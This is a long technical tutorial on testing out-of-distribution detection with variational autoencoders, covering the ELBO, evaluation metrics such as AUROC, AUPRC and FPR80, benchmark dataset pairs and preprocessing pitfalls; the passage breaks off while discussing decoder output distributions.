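# How to test out-of-distribution detection with variational autoencoders: datasets, scores, AUROC, AUPRC and FPR80

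## What the test measures and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether a new input comes from the same source as a model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters because a trained model gives an answer for any input. A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will label a picture of a house number as an animal or a vehicle, sometimes with high confidence. Such a mistake could cause harm in medical diagnosis or driving. A filter that rejected OOD inputs before they reached the classifier would help.

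A variational autoencoder (VAE) is one candidate for the filter. It is a neural network that models what the images in a dataset look like, and it learns without labels or examples of foreign images. After training, it gives any new image a number, and researchers hope that familiar and unfamiliar images get different numbers. To check, they train a VAE on one public dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They then mix CIFAR-10 images not used in training with images from another dataset, such as SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, and look at how well the VAE's numbers separate the two. The shorthand for this pair is CIFAR-10/SVHN, with the training dataset first.

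Researchers define OOD in different ways. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses the term for images from a different distribution than the training data. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for inputs whose class is not among the training classes. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) uses it for inputs that have low density under the training distribution. The test does not require choosing between these definitions, because it labels each image according to the dataset it came from.

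That shortcut can make a detector look worse than it is. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained a classifier with a VAE-style encoder on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. They looked at the ten images with the most unusual encodings in a mix of upright and upside-down clothes. Two of the ten were upright pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers, which is rare in Fashion-MNIST. Flagging such a picture is arguably correct, but the test counts it as a false alarm.

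### The VAE and the ELBO

A VAE models each input $x$ as generated from a shorter list of hidden numbers, the latent variables $z$. The prior $p(z)$ is a distribution over $z$, usually a standard Gaussian (mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension). The decoder $p_\theta(x|z)$ is a neural network that turns a given $z$ into a distribution over inputs. In the VAEs of Xiao and colleagues, for example, the decoder outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible intensities at every pixel and colour channel. The encoder $q_\phi(z|x)$ is a second network that takes an input and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the latent values that could have produced it.

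The likelihood of an input under this model is an average over everything the decoder might have started from:

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

For images nobody can compute this integral directly. What one can compute is a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

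The expectation is the reconstruction term. We estimate it by drawing several values of $z$ from the encoder's Gaussian and averaging the log probability that the decoder gives to the original input for each one. The result is high when the decoder can closely reconstruct the input from the latent variables.

The other term, which the ELBO subtracts, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far the encoder's Gaussian for this input lies from the prior. For a single latent variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, compared with a standard Gaussian, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the divergence is about 0.82 nats (units of natural logarithm), and increasing the mean to $\mu=3$ raises it to about 4.82. When the latent variables are independent, their divergences add up, and Xiao and colleagues use 100 of them. An encoder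 could reduce the KL term to zero by returning the prior for every input, but then $z$ would carry no information about $x$ and the decoder could not use it to reconstruct the input. Training balances the two terms by adjusting both networks to maximise the average ELBO over the training images, an objective that doesn't involve any other dataset.

The gap between the ELBO and the true log likelihood is the KL divergence from the encoder's Gaussian to the exact distribution of $z$ given $x$. A better encoder therefore gives a tighter bound, but the encoder's accuracy, and so the tightness of the bound, can vary from input to input.

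### Why low likelihood looked like a good alarm

The reasoning behind likelihood as a detector goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop on novelty detection, and it is simple. A density over all possible images has to integrate to one, so whatever a model spends on animals and vehicles is not available for anything else. Maximising likelihood also pulls the model towards the true distribution $p^*$ of the training data. For $N$ training images,

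$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p^*\,\|\,p_\theta\big] \;\approx\; -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_n) \;-\; \mathbb{H}[p^*]$$

where the entropy $\mathbb{H}[p^*]$ is a constant that training cannot affect. Raising the average log likelihood therefore shrinks the divergence. If the fit is good, and if house numbers are rare under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, they should get low likelihood under the model too. One can already see a soft spot. The average runs over training images only, so it constrains the model's behaviour on foreign images indirectly, through the requirement that the total come to one.

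*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that, contrary to expectation, a generative model can assign higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to test images from the dataset it was trained on. Its main experiments used Glow, a flow-based model that transforms images into latent variables reversibly, so the likelihood can be computed exactly. The paper reported bits per dimension, which is the negative log likelihood divided by the number of values in the image and by $\ln 2$, so a lower figure means a more likely image. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the average log likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher for SVHN images. The same reversal occurred when Glow was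 trained on Fashion-MNIST, with averages of 2.958 on Fashion-MNIST test images and 1.833 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

The histograms showed the whole distribution of SVHN images shifted towards higher likelihood, so outliers did not explain the result. VAEs and PixelCNNs (models that predict an image pixel by pixel) showed the same shift. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

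Nalisnick and colleagues showed their VAE result only as histograms, but Xiao and colleagues later reported numbers. Their CIFAR-10 VAE averaged 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 3.63 on SVHN, so it made the same mistake as their Glow model but by a smaller margin (0.49 compared with 1.40). Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, trace the problem to low-level features, such as edges, that very different datasets share. In much of the work that followed, researchers looked for a score that would separate the datasets better than likelihood did, and they needed a common way to compare the candidates.

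### Scores, thresholds and the table of counts

An OOD score is one number per input. From here on, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, and OOD inputs are the positive class, the one the detector is meant to detect. For likelihood, the ELBO and the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, a small value suggests an OOD input, so all three need a minus sign before they can serve as scores.

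A score becomes a detector only with a threshold: flag everything above it and let the rest through. Suppose a test uses 1,000 OOD images and 1,000 ID images, and that some threshold gives these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged as OOD | Passed as ID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 800 true positives (TP) | 200 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| ID images | 150 false positives (FP) | 850 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |

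The basic rates all come from this table.

- The true positive rate, also known as recall, is TP/(TP+FN), the share of OOD images that the threshold catches. Here it is 800/1,000, or 0.80.
- The false positive rate is FP/(FP+TN), the share of ID images that raise a false alarm. Here it is 150/1,000, or 0.15.
- Precision is TP/(TP+FP), the share of flagged images that really are OOD. Here it is 800/950, or about 0.84.

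Lowering the threshold flags more images of both kinds, so TPR and FPR rise or stay the same. Neither depends on the proportion of OOD images, because each is calculated from a single row of the table. Precision does, because it uses both rows. With the same detector and score distributions but 5,000 ID images instead of 1,000, false positives rise to 750 and precision falls to 800/1,550, or about 0.52, because the prevalence, the share of positives among the images tested, drops from a half to a sixth.

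The choice of positive class matters just as much. If ID images are the positives, as in Liang and colleagues' work, the same table gives a TPR of 0.85, an FPR of 0.20 and a precision of about 0.81. The choice also changes the meaning of "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". For Liang and colleagues, it is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of ID images. With OOD as the positive class, it is the share of ID images that the detector flags as OOD when it detects 95% of OOD images. Two papers' figures for this metric are therefore comparable only if both use the same positive class.

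### The test in five steps

1. Train the VAE on the training split of the ID dataset, with no labels and no OOD images.
2. Compute the score for images from the test split of the ID dataset and for images from the OOD dataset. The ID images have to be ones that played no part in training, since a model may fit its training images slightly better than fresh ones: the CIFAR-10 Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on training images and 3.464 on test images. Havtorn and colleagues compared the scores of the ID training and test splits and found no difference beyond sampling error, which is a cheap check that a high result does not merely reflect memorised images.
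3. Balance the two groups. Xiao and colleagues draw 5,000 images at random from each dataset, and Havtorn and colleagues keep the whole of the smaller set and sample equally many from the larger one.
4. Pool the images and rank them by score. Every possible threshold cuts the ranked list at one place, and every cut gives one table of counts like the one above.
5. Summarise the ranking. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR across all thresholds, and it equals the chance that a random OOD image scores above a random ID image (ties count half). AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. FPR80 is the FPR at the one threshold that catches 80% of the OOD images. In the invented table the threshold happens to do exactly that, so FPR80 is 0.15.

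Apart from training, the procedure uses only a list of scores and a list of labels. It doesn't depend on the model's internals, which is why researchers could apply it to VAEs after it had been used with a different kind of model.

### Where the procedure came from

These metrics were first used with classifiers. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used a classifier's highest class probability for an image as a sign of familiarity. They reported AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, and added the area under the precision-recall curve because AUROC is less suitable when one class is much rarer than the other. Liang and colleagues reported both, along with the FPR at 95% TPR (FPR95). On a CIFAR-10 classifier with cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, their method lowered FPR95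 from 34.7% to 4.3%. By early 2018, DeVries and Taylor were already referring to "the established metrics for this task" in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*.

Soon afterwards, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied the metrics to a generative model, PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. They made OOD the positive class. With negative log likelihood per pixel as the score, PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 15.8% on CIFAR-10/SVHN, far worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, and an FPR95 of 98.8%. They used five ID images for every OOD image, so their precision figures are not comparable with those from balanced tests. They also wrote the false positive rate as FPR*N*, where *N* is a free parameter that they set to 95 for images and 90 for text.

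Ren and colleagues used equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs and reported AUROC, AUPRC and FPR80, a combination that VAE papers later adopted. Their models were PixelCNN++ for images and a recurrent network for DNA sequences, not VAEs. They describe the three metrics as commonly used and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Alemi and colleagues.

Alemi and colleagues report the false positive rate only at 95% TPR, and Hendrycks and colleagues use 95% and 90%, so the 80% level matches neither. Ren and colleagues give no reason for it where they introduce the metrics, and neither do Xiao and colleagues or Havtorn and colleagues, who use it later. An earlier paper may justify the choice. Otherwise, 80% is best read as a convention that makes results comparable. Using it does not imply that a detector that misses one OOD input in five is good enough for any particular purpose.

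Alemi and colleagues' results also show why it is important to check that higher scores indicate the positive class. They report the area under the precision-recall curve twice, once with each class as positive, which is good practice. But for one classifier that separates clothing from random noise with an AUROC of 99.2%, the area with OOD as positive is 30.7%. If the two groups are equally large, a perfectly inverted ranking would get 30.7% ($1-\ln 2$), the lowest value possible for large samples. Across their OOD results, a higher AUROC broadly goes with a lower precision-recall area for OOD. The most likely explanation is that they changed the positive class but not the sign of the score.

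Xiao and colleagues applied the three metrics to VAEs in 2020. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues had reached an AUROC of 0.930 with PixelCNN++. When Xiao and colleagues computed the same kind of ratio with VAEs, the AUROC was 0.265, which means the score ranked in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the wrong order more often than not. How well a score works with one kind of generative model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with another, so a score intended for a VAE has to be tested on a VAE.

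In 2021, Havtorn and colleagues used the same metrics and balanced groups to test hierarchical VAEs, which stack several layers of latent variables. They also point out that computing any of these metrics requires OOD examples, but a detector in use faces inputs that no one has collected in advance. They suggest setting the threshold from ID data alone, for instance at the highest false alarm rate on ID test images that the user will tolerate. This sets the FPR, but the TPR on new kinds of input remains unknown.

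## Choosing and preparing the datasets

AUROC, AUPRC and FPR80 measure how well a score separates two groups of images, but not which differences between the groups cause the separation. Datasets differ in subject, but also in brightness, contrast, the amount of empty background and the software used to resize the images, and any of these can affect a VAE's score. The meaning of a high AUROC therefore depends on which images were tested and how they were prepared.

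### The usual pairs and the wider sets

Most VAE papers begin with Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and CIFAR-10/SVHN, the two pairs on which likelihood first failed as an out-of-distribution score. Fashion-MNIST and MNIST each contain 70,000 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, mostly of a bright object on a black background, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN both contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Although the formats match, a person can tell clothes from digits, or animals from house numbers, at a glance.

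In both pairs, the OOD images tend to be simpler than the ID images. A digit has less detail than a patterned shirt, and a house number has less than a dog on grass. A score that flagged every simple image would do well on both pairs, even though it would miss complicated OOD images. Xiao and colleagues therefore add other datasets, two of which they generate themselves.

| OOD set | Contents | What it adds |
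|---|---|---|
| KMNIST | Handwritten Japanese characters | Strokes like MNIST's, but more intricate |
| notMNIST | Letters in many typefaces | Solid shapes with sharp edges |
| LSUN | Photographs, mainly of rooms and buildings | Natural texture close to CIFAR-10's |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces | Natural texture again, with one kind of subject |
| Noise | Every pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 255 | The most complex images possible |
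| Constant | One random value per channel, the same at every pixel | The simplest images possible |

LSUN and CelebA are the hard datasets for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 to detect as out-of-distribution. None of the seven scores that Xiao and colleagues tried had an AUROC above 0.72 on either dataset, which they attribute to the images having a similar texture to CIFAR-10.

Noise and constant images are useful as a pair because their likelihoods fall on opposite sides of the ID data's. Under the CIFAR-10 VAE of Xiao and colleagues, the average negative log likelihood per pixel value was 2.49 for constant images, 4.12 for CIFAR-10 and 5.98 for noise. Likelihood therefore separated noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly (AUROC 1), but it usually ranked constant images as less anomalous than CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 0.258). A score that subtracts the size of the image's PNG file from the negative log likelihood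 had the opposite result, with an AUROC of 0.032 on noise and 1 on constant images. Testing on only one of the two sets would have hidden the failure of one of the scores.

Noise images are also useful for checking the likelihood code. A value drawn uniformly from 256 possibilities has an entropy of exactly 8 bits, so no model can average fewer than 8 bits per dimension on uniform noise. Xiao and colleagues label their figures as bits per dimension, but their noise figure of 5.98 is below that limit. The most likely explanation is that the VAE figures for the CIFAR-10 model are in nats, since 5.98 nats is 8.63 bits. If so, the VAE's gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 0.71 bits per dimension instead of 0.49, still only half the gap they found with Glow.

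There are only 256 possible constant greyscale images, so a sample of 5,000 for testing a Fashion-MNIST VAE repeats each one about twenty times. The AUROC is then computed from 256 distinct inputs, and a larger sample would not add more.

Testing one ID dataset against several OOD sets is still normal practice. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, study how to divide a fixed number of latent dimensions among the layers of a hierarchical VAE. They report that the best division for an ID dataset carries over from one OOD set to another, a claim that requires testing on more than one OOD set.

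### Both directions of a pair

CIFAR-10/SVHN and SVHN/CIFAR-10 are different tests, even though they use the same two datasets. With the ELBO of a hierarchical VAE as the score, Havtorn and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.083 on the first and 0.992 on the second. They got 0.268 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and 1.000 on MNIST/Fashion-MNIST.

Their explanation is that a model trained on complex images must learn many low-level features, which also describe simpler images well, while a model trained on simple images learns too few to describe complex ones. Training on the simpler dataset therefore makes the test far easier for likelihood, and a paper that reported only that direction would make likelihood look like an excellent detector.

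Testing only the difficult direction isn't enough, because a correction that improves likelihood-based detection in one direction can worsen it in the other, as these AUROC figures from Xiao and colleagues show. The last column is their own score, likelihood regret, which measures how much the ELBO improves when one refits the encoder to the single input being scored.

| Pair | Likelihood | Likelihood corrected by PNG size | Likelihood regret |
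|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| SVHN/CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.524 | 0.924 |

The PNG correction has the best result of the three on the usual pair, but it is barely better than guessing when the two datasets swap roles. CIFAR-10 images compress poorly, so the correction subtracts a large amount from their scores and cancels the signal from the likelihood.

The asymmetry of likelihood is common but not universal. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained convolutional VAEs and found that likelihood did poorly on SVHN/CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.574, but decently on CIFAR-10/SVHN. They note the conflict with Nalisnick and colleagues without explaining it. Since nobody can predict which direction will be harder for a new model, it makes sense to train a VAE on each dataset and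 report both results.

### Splits

When an OOD dataset has no official test split, Xiao and colleagues draw images from it at random. This is harmless because the VAE was not trained on any of those images. Testing on images from an OOD training split is a problem only if someone tunes the score on OOD images, and then the tuning images must stay out of the final comparison.

The choice of split matters for the ID images, because a high AUROC on training images could reflect either where the images came from or whether the VAE was trained on them. In the extreme case, a VAE that had memorised its training set would separate the training images from the OOD images perfectly, but would wrongly flag every new ID image as OOD.

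A milder version appears in experiments by Xiao and colleagues. When they gave the convolutional layers of their CIFAR-10 VAE four times as many channels, the AUROC of likelihood regret on SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.79. They found that the larger networks overfitted, which raises the regret of ID test images. The regret of training images would probably not have risen in the same way, so scoring those images would have hidden the decline.

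In the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood gap between training and test images is about 240 bits per image. This is small compared with the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it could be a large part of the measured difference for an OOD set whose likelihoods are close to those of CIFAR-10.

### Resizing, channels and binarisation

A VAE accepts images of one size with a fixed number of channels, so most OOD datasets need converting. Xiao and colleagues resize all images to 32 by 32 pixels. For a VAE trained on greyscale Fashion-MNIST images, they keep only the first channel of each colour image (red, in the usual order). For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, they copy the single channel of each greyscale image into all three colour channels.

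These choices are reasonable, but they affect what the test measures. An MNIST digit copied into three channels has no colour, which is rare among CIFAR-10 photographs, so a detector could flag it for the missing colour without responding to its shape. CIFAR-10/SVHN needs no such conversion, which is one reason to prefer it as the main colour pair.

Havtorn and colleagues instead leave grey images at 28 by 28 pixels and train on dynamically binarised Fashion-MNIST: each time a pixel is used, it is set to white with a probability equal to its brightness and to black otherwise. The decoder then needs to output only one probability per pixel, whereas the VAEs of Xiao and colleagues output 256. This difference alone makes the likelihoods incomparable. The hierarchical VAE averaged 0.420 bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST and the VAE of Xiao and colleagues 3.20, but a model that gives every pixel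 value equal probability would average 1 bit on binary pixels and 8 bits on pixels with 256 levels.

Binarisation also changes which images are complicated. A black pixel always stays black, so it takes almost no bits to encode under a good model. A pixel at 10% brightness turns white one time in ten and takes at least 0.47 bits on average, while a mid-grey pixel turns white half the time and takes a full bit. A smooth grey coat therefore becomes random speckle, but an MNIST digit, which is nearly black and white already, hardly changes. In the extreme case, binarisation erases the contrast between the two synthetic sets of Xiao and colleagues, because a constant mid-grey image and an image of uniform noise both turn into independent coin tosses that no detector could tell apart. Two papers can therefore both report "Fashion-MNIST/MNIST" after testing their VAEs on rather different images.

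### Traces of processing

Resizing an image can leave traces in its pixel values. For example, linear interpolation can enlarge a row of pixels with the values 10, 50 and 30 to 10, 30, 50, 40 and 30. Every second value is the average of its neighbours and adds no information. The enlarged picture is smoother than one photographed at that size, and a VAE with a limited number of latent variables can reconstruct smooth pictures more accurately, whatever they show. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If only one of the two datasets has been resized or compressed in this way, the score may separate processed images from unprocessed ones.

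Padding can also distort the test. Enlarging a 28 by 28 image to 32 by 32 with a black border adds 240 black pixels, or 23% of the enlarged image. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the share of zero pixels in an image and its log likelihood under their PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST. Adding a border only to the OOD images shifts their likelihood for a reason unrelated to their content, but if both datasets get the same border, the model learns it during training and the effect largely cancels out. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they enlarged the small grey images by padding or interpolation.

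Havtorn and colleagues show that a change of image format can greatly affect detection. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets in black on white, whereas Fashion-MNIST has bright objects on black. They suspected that the white background made Omniglot artificially easy to detect, so they made a second version in which each pixel value $x$ became $255-x$. The AUROC of the ELBO fell from 0.898 to 0.261, which showed that most of the apparent success had come from the background. The same inversion barely changed the AUROC for SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys (0.982 and 0.965), so a change that is harmless for one dataset may not be harmless for another.

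Williamson and colleagues similarly warn that generative models may rely too heavily on colour or texture. A practical safeguard is to process a copy of the ID test images in the same way as the OOD images, then test it against the originals. For instance, if the OOD images were JPEG files enlarged from a lower resolution, one can shrink, compress and enlarge the ID copies. Both groups have the same content, so an AUROC far from 0.5 shows that the score responds to the processing.

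### Balancing, and testing the ID data against itself

For CIFAR-10/SVHN, the balancing rule from Havtorn and colleagues uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 of the 26,032 SVHN test images. Xiao and colleagues use 5,000 from each dataset. Only AUPRC needs groups of equal size. For AUROC and FPR80, discarding images just makes the estimate less precise.

How much precision is at stake? If a score has the same distribution in both groups, and ties are negligible, the standard error of AUROC with $m$ and $n$ images is

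$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

With 5,000 images from each dataset, this is 0.0058, and with 10,000 it is 0.0041. A difference of a few thousandths between two scores on separate random samples is therefore not worth interpreting. Using the same images for every score removes some of this noise from the comparison.

The formula also helps with the most useful control in the whole procedure, which is to test the ID dataset against itself. When both groups come from the same source, AUROC should be 0.5, and with equal groups AUPRC should be about 0.5 as well. FPR80 should be 0.8, because a threshold that catches 80% of one group also catches about 80% of the other. Havtorn and colleagues report these figures for the ELBO:

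| Dataset tested against itself | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.476 | 0.484 | 0.816 |
| MNIST | 0.488 | 0.486 | 0.807 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.485 | 0.488 | 0.817 |
| SVHN | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.702 |

The first three datasets come close to the expected values, though 0.476 is nearly six standard errors from 0.5 if each group had 10,000 images. SVHN is much further off, at 0.599. Even with only 1,000 images per group, that would be more than seven standard errors from 0.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

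Havtorn and colleagues do not state which two samples these rows compare. If they are the training and test splits, the SVHN row is hard to reconcile with the main text, which reports agreement between those splits. Perhaps the two SVHN samples differ in content, or the VAE fits one better than the other. Either way, the row shows that, with this VAE and this score, an AUROC of 0.6 against a new dataset would be no evidence that the score detects that dataset as out-of-distribution.

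The control is worth running in two forms. Splitting the ID test images into random halves checks the code and the sampling, and should give an AUROC of 0.5 within the standard error. Comparing training images with test images also reveals memorisation and any difference between the official splits. Neither form can detect a score with the wrong sign, because reversing the ranking leaves an AUROC of 0.5 unchanged. Uniform noise can help detect this error, since it should be strongly OOD under a likelihood score.

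### Withheld classes and newly discovered bacteria

Taking the in-distribution and OOD images from the same dataset avoids most differences in format. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato train a VAE on eight of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes and use the other two as OOD. They repeat this five times so that every class is withheld once, in the pairs T-shirts and trousers, pullovers and dresses, coats and sandals, shirts and sneakers, and bags and ankle boots. All the images have the same format and went through the same processing, which leaves far fewer superficial differences that could help a score separate the two groups.

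This task is much harder than Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, where the paper's best method had an AUROC of 0.921. The best average over the five withheld pairs was 0.693, and likelihood averaged only 0.565. Low scores are to be expected when shirts are withheld, because the training data still contains T-shirts, pullovers and coats. Bags don't closely resemble any other class, so the withheld classes probably differ a lot in difficulty, and results for each pair would be more informative than the average.

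The design also changed which method performed best. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato flag an input when a collection of VAEs, sampled to reflect uncertainty about the decoder's parameters, assign it widely differing likelihoods. A version that also varied the encoder did better on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST (0.921 against 0.904), while the version with a shared encoder did better on withheld classes (0.693 against 0.683). The second difference is small and they report no error bars for it, but it fits their explanation that a shared encoder generalises better when ID and OOD images are similar.

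The standard Fashion-MNIST test split contains only 2,000 images from two withheld classes, so a group of 5,000 OOD images needs another source. The training images of those classes are suitable, since the VAE never trained on them.

Ren and colleagues split their classes by date of discovery. They identify bacteria from fragments of DNA, a task in which new classes keep appearing. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet known. They train on ten classes discovered before 2011, tune on 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016, and use 60 discovered after 2016 as the OOD test set. Each class has 100,000 sequences of 250 bases, a common output length for sequencing machines.

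Unlike an arbitrary choice of classes, a split by date reproduces the situation of a laboratory that trained its model in 2011 and kept using it, and it stops researchers from choosing the OOD classes that suit their method. It does not remove every shortcut, however. A sequence's GC-content, the share of its bases that are G or C, ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Ren and colleagues found that it heavily affected the likelihood under their recurrent network, much as black background does in Fashion-MNIST.

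This dataset also has a measure of difficulty that image pairs lack, because Ren and colleagues computed the genetic distance from each OOD class to the nearest training class. This distance had a correlation of 0.57 with the AUROC of their likelihood ratio across classes, so more distant classes were generally easier to detect. A method can also do well on an easy image pair and fail on this dataset. For example, a method that measures how far an input lies from the training classes in a classifier's last layer had an AUROC of 0.942 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and 0.525 on the bacteria. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because the OOD classes are interleaved with the training classes in the family tree. None of their models were VAEs, so these figures do not predict how a VAE would do, but the dataset would be equally suitable for testing one.

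### What should count as out-of-distribution

These designs reflect different ideas of what a detector is for. The test classifies inputs by source, as do Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, who ask whether an input came from the training distribution or a different one. Three other definitions are attempts to describe what makes an input foreign.

The unseen-label definition used by Ren and colleagues suits tests with bacteria or withheld classes of clothing, where the goal is to detect inputs for which a classifier has no correct label. It treats every unusual member of a known class as ID, including the striped dresses and high-roped sandals that got the lowest likelihood ratios among their Fashion-MNIST images.

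The low-density definition of Xiao and colleagues needs no labels, but nobody knows the true density of natural images, and low density is not quite the same as being unlikely to occur. In a standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre. The density at the centre is roughly $e^{49.5}$, or $3\times10^{21}$, times as high as it is at that distance. Density alone would therefore rank the centre as the most ordinary point, even though a sample almost never lands near it.

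Havtorn and colleagues design their scores on the assumption that OOD inputs differ in high-level content, meaning what the picture shows rather than its edges and shading. This is close to what people usually mean by OOD, though someone has to decide what counts as content. They say their scores would probably fail if the inputs differed in low-level statistics instead, and they sketch a complementary score for such cases but don't test it.

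The definitions disagree about a photograph of a frog from the CIFAR-10 test set with its colour removed. It is ID by label, because frogs are one of the ten training classes, and ID by content, because it still shows the same frog. But it is presumably OOD by density, because photographs whose three colour channels are equal at every pixel are rare in CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues used grey-scaled CIFAR-10 as an OOD set when tuning their method for CIFAR-10/SVHN, although every image in it belongs to a class that their own definition treats as ID.

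Whether a detector should flag the grey frog depends on its use. Flagging it is a false alarm when someone is sorting animal pictures by species, but when someone is monitoring a camera, the loss of colour may be the fault the detector is meant to find. A test built only from new kinds of object would not show whether the detector can find that fault.

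## Turning a trained VAE into an out-of-distribution score

An out-of-distribution score can be built from the ELBO that a trained VAE gives an image and from the latent values that its encoder produces. Using the ELBO alone is simplest, but it often scores images from simple outside datasets as in-distribution. Most alternatives therefore compare the ELBO with a second quantity, such as another bound, another model's likelihood or the length of a compressed file, in the hope of cancelling out the cause of this error.

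### The negative ELBO and bits per dimension

Suppose a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 receives a picture of a house number. The picture's reconstruction term is −11,000 nats and its KL term is 150 nats, so the ELBO is −11,150 and the OOD score, the negative ELBO, is 11,150. A photograph of a dog from the CIFAR-10 test set has a reconstruction term of −12,490 and a KL term of 160, which gives a score of 12,650. The dog gets the higher score, so it is wrongly ranked as more out-of-distribution than the house number. Both examples are invented, but their scores are close to the averages that Xiao and colleagues report for SVHN and CIFAR-10, if those are in nats.

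Papers usually convert such totals to bits per dimension, where $d$ is the number of values in the image:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = \frac{-\log p_\theta(x)}{d\,\ln 2}$$

With $d = 3{,}072$, the house number image has a score of 5.24 bits per dimension and the dog image 5.94. When all images have the same size, the conversion divides every score by the same constant, so it cannot change the ranking or any metric based on the ranking. Units matter for scores that combine the likelihood with another quantity.

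For a tighter bound than the ELBO, one draws $K$ latent vectors from the encoder's Gaussian and averages their importance weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_\theta(x|z^k)\,p(z^k)}{q_\phi(z^k|x)}\right]$$

With $K=1$ this is the ELBO, and as $K$ grows it approaches $\log p_\theta(x)$. Suppose two draws for the house number have log weights of −11,140 and −11,160. The average of the logarithms is −11,150, but the logarithm of the average weight is −11,140.7, because the larger weight dominates the sum. The code has to subtract the largest log weight before exponentiating, since $e^{-11140}$ is too small for a computer to store.

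A tighter bound is a better estimate of the likelihood, but not necessarily a better OOD score. The gap between the ELBO and the log likelihood is the encoder's error on a given image. If the encoder is less accurate on unfamiliar images, this error raises their scores, and increasing $K$ reduces that effect. Several of the scores below try to isolate this error.

Another method takes less computation and still uses the likelihood, but treats both very high and very low values as signs that an image is OOD. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato describe this typicality score as the absolute difference between an image's log likelihood and the average over the training images. If the training average were −12,650, the house number would score 1,500 and the dog 0. The score assumes that ID likelihoods cluster tightly, and it cannot detect an OOD image whose likelihood is average. Its inventors focused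 on testing batches of images rather than single ones.

### How the decoder's output distribution changes the number

The reconstruction term is a log probability, so its size depends on what kind of distribution the decoder outputs for each pixel value.

A Bernoulli decoder outputs the probability $\pi$ that a pixel is white. A white pixel adds $-\log_2\pi$ bits to the score, and a black pixel adds $-\log_2(1-\pi)$. The formula also returns a number for a grey pixel, but that number does not measure the likelihood of a grey value. As with binarised images, a grey pixel adds more bits than a black one even when the prediction is perfect, so the score depends on how much grey an image contains.

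A 256-way categorical decoder treats pixel intensities as unordered classes, so the penalty for missing by one level could be as large as for missing by a hundred. The network has to learn from data that 127 and 128 are nearly the same.

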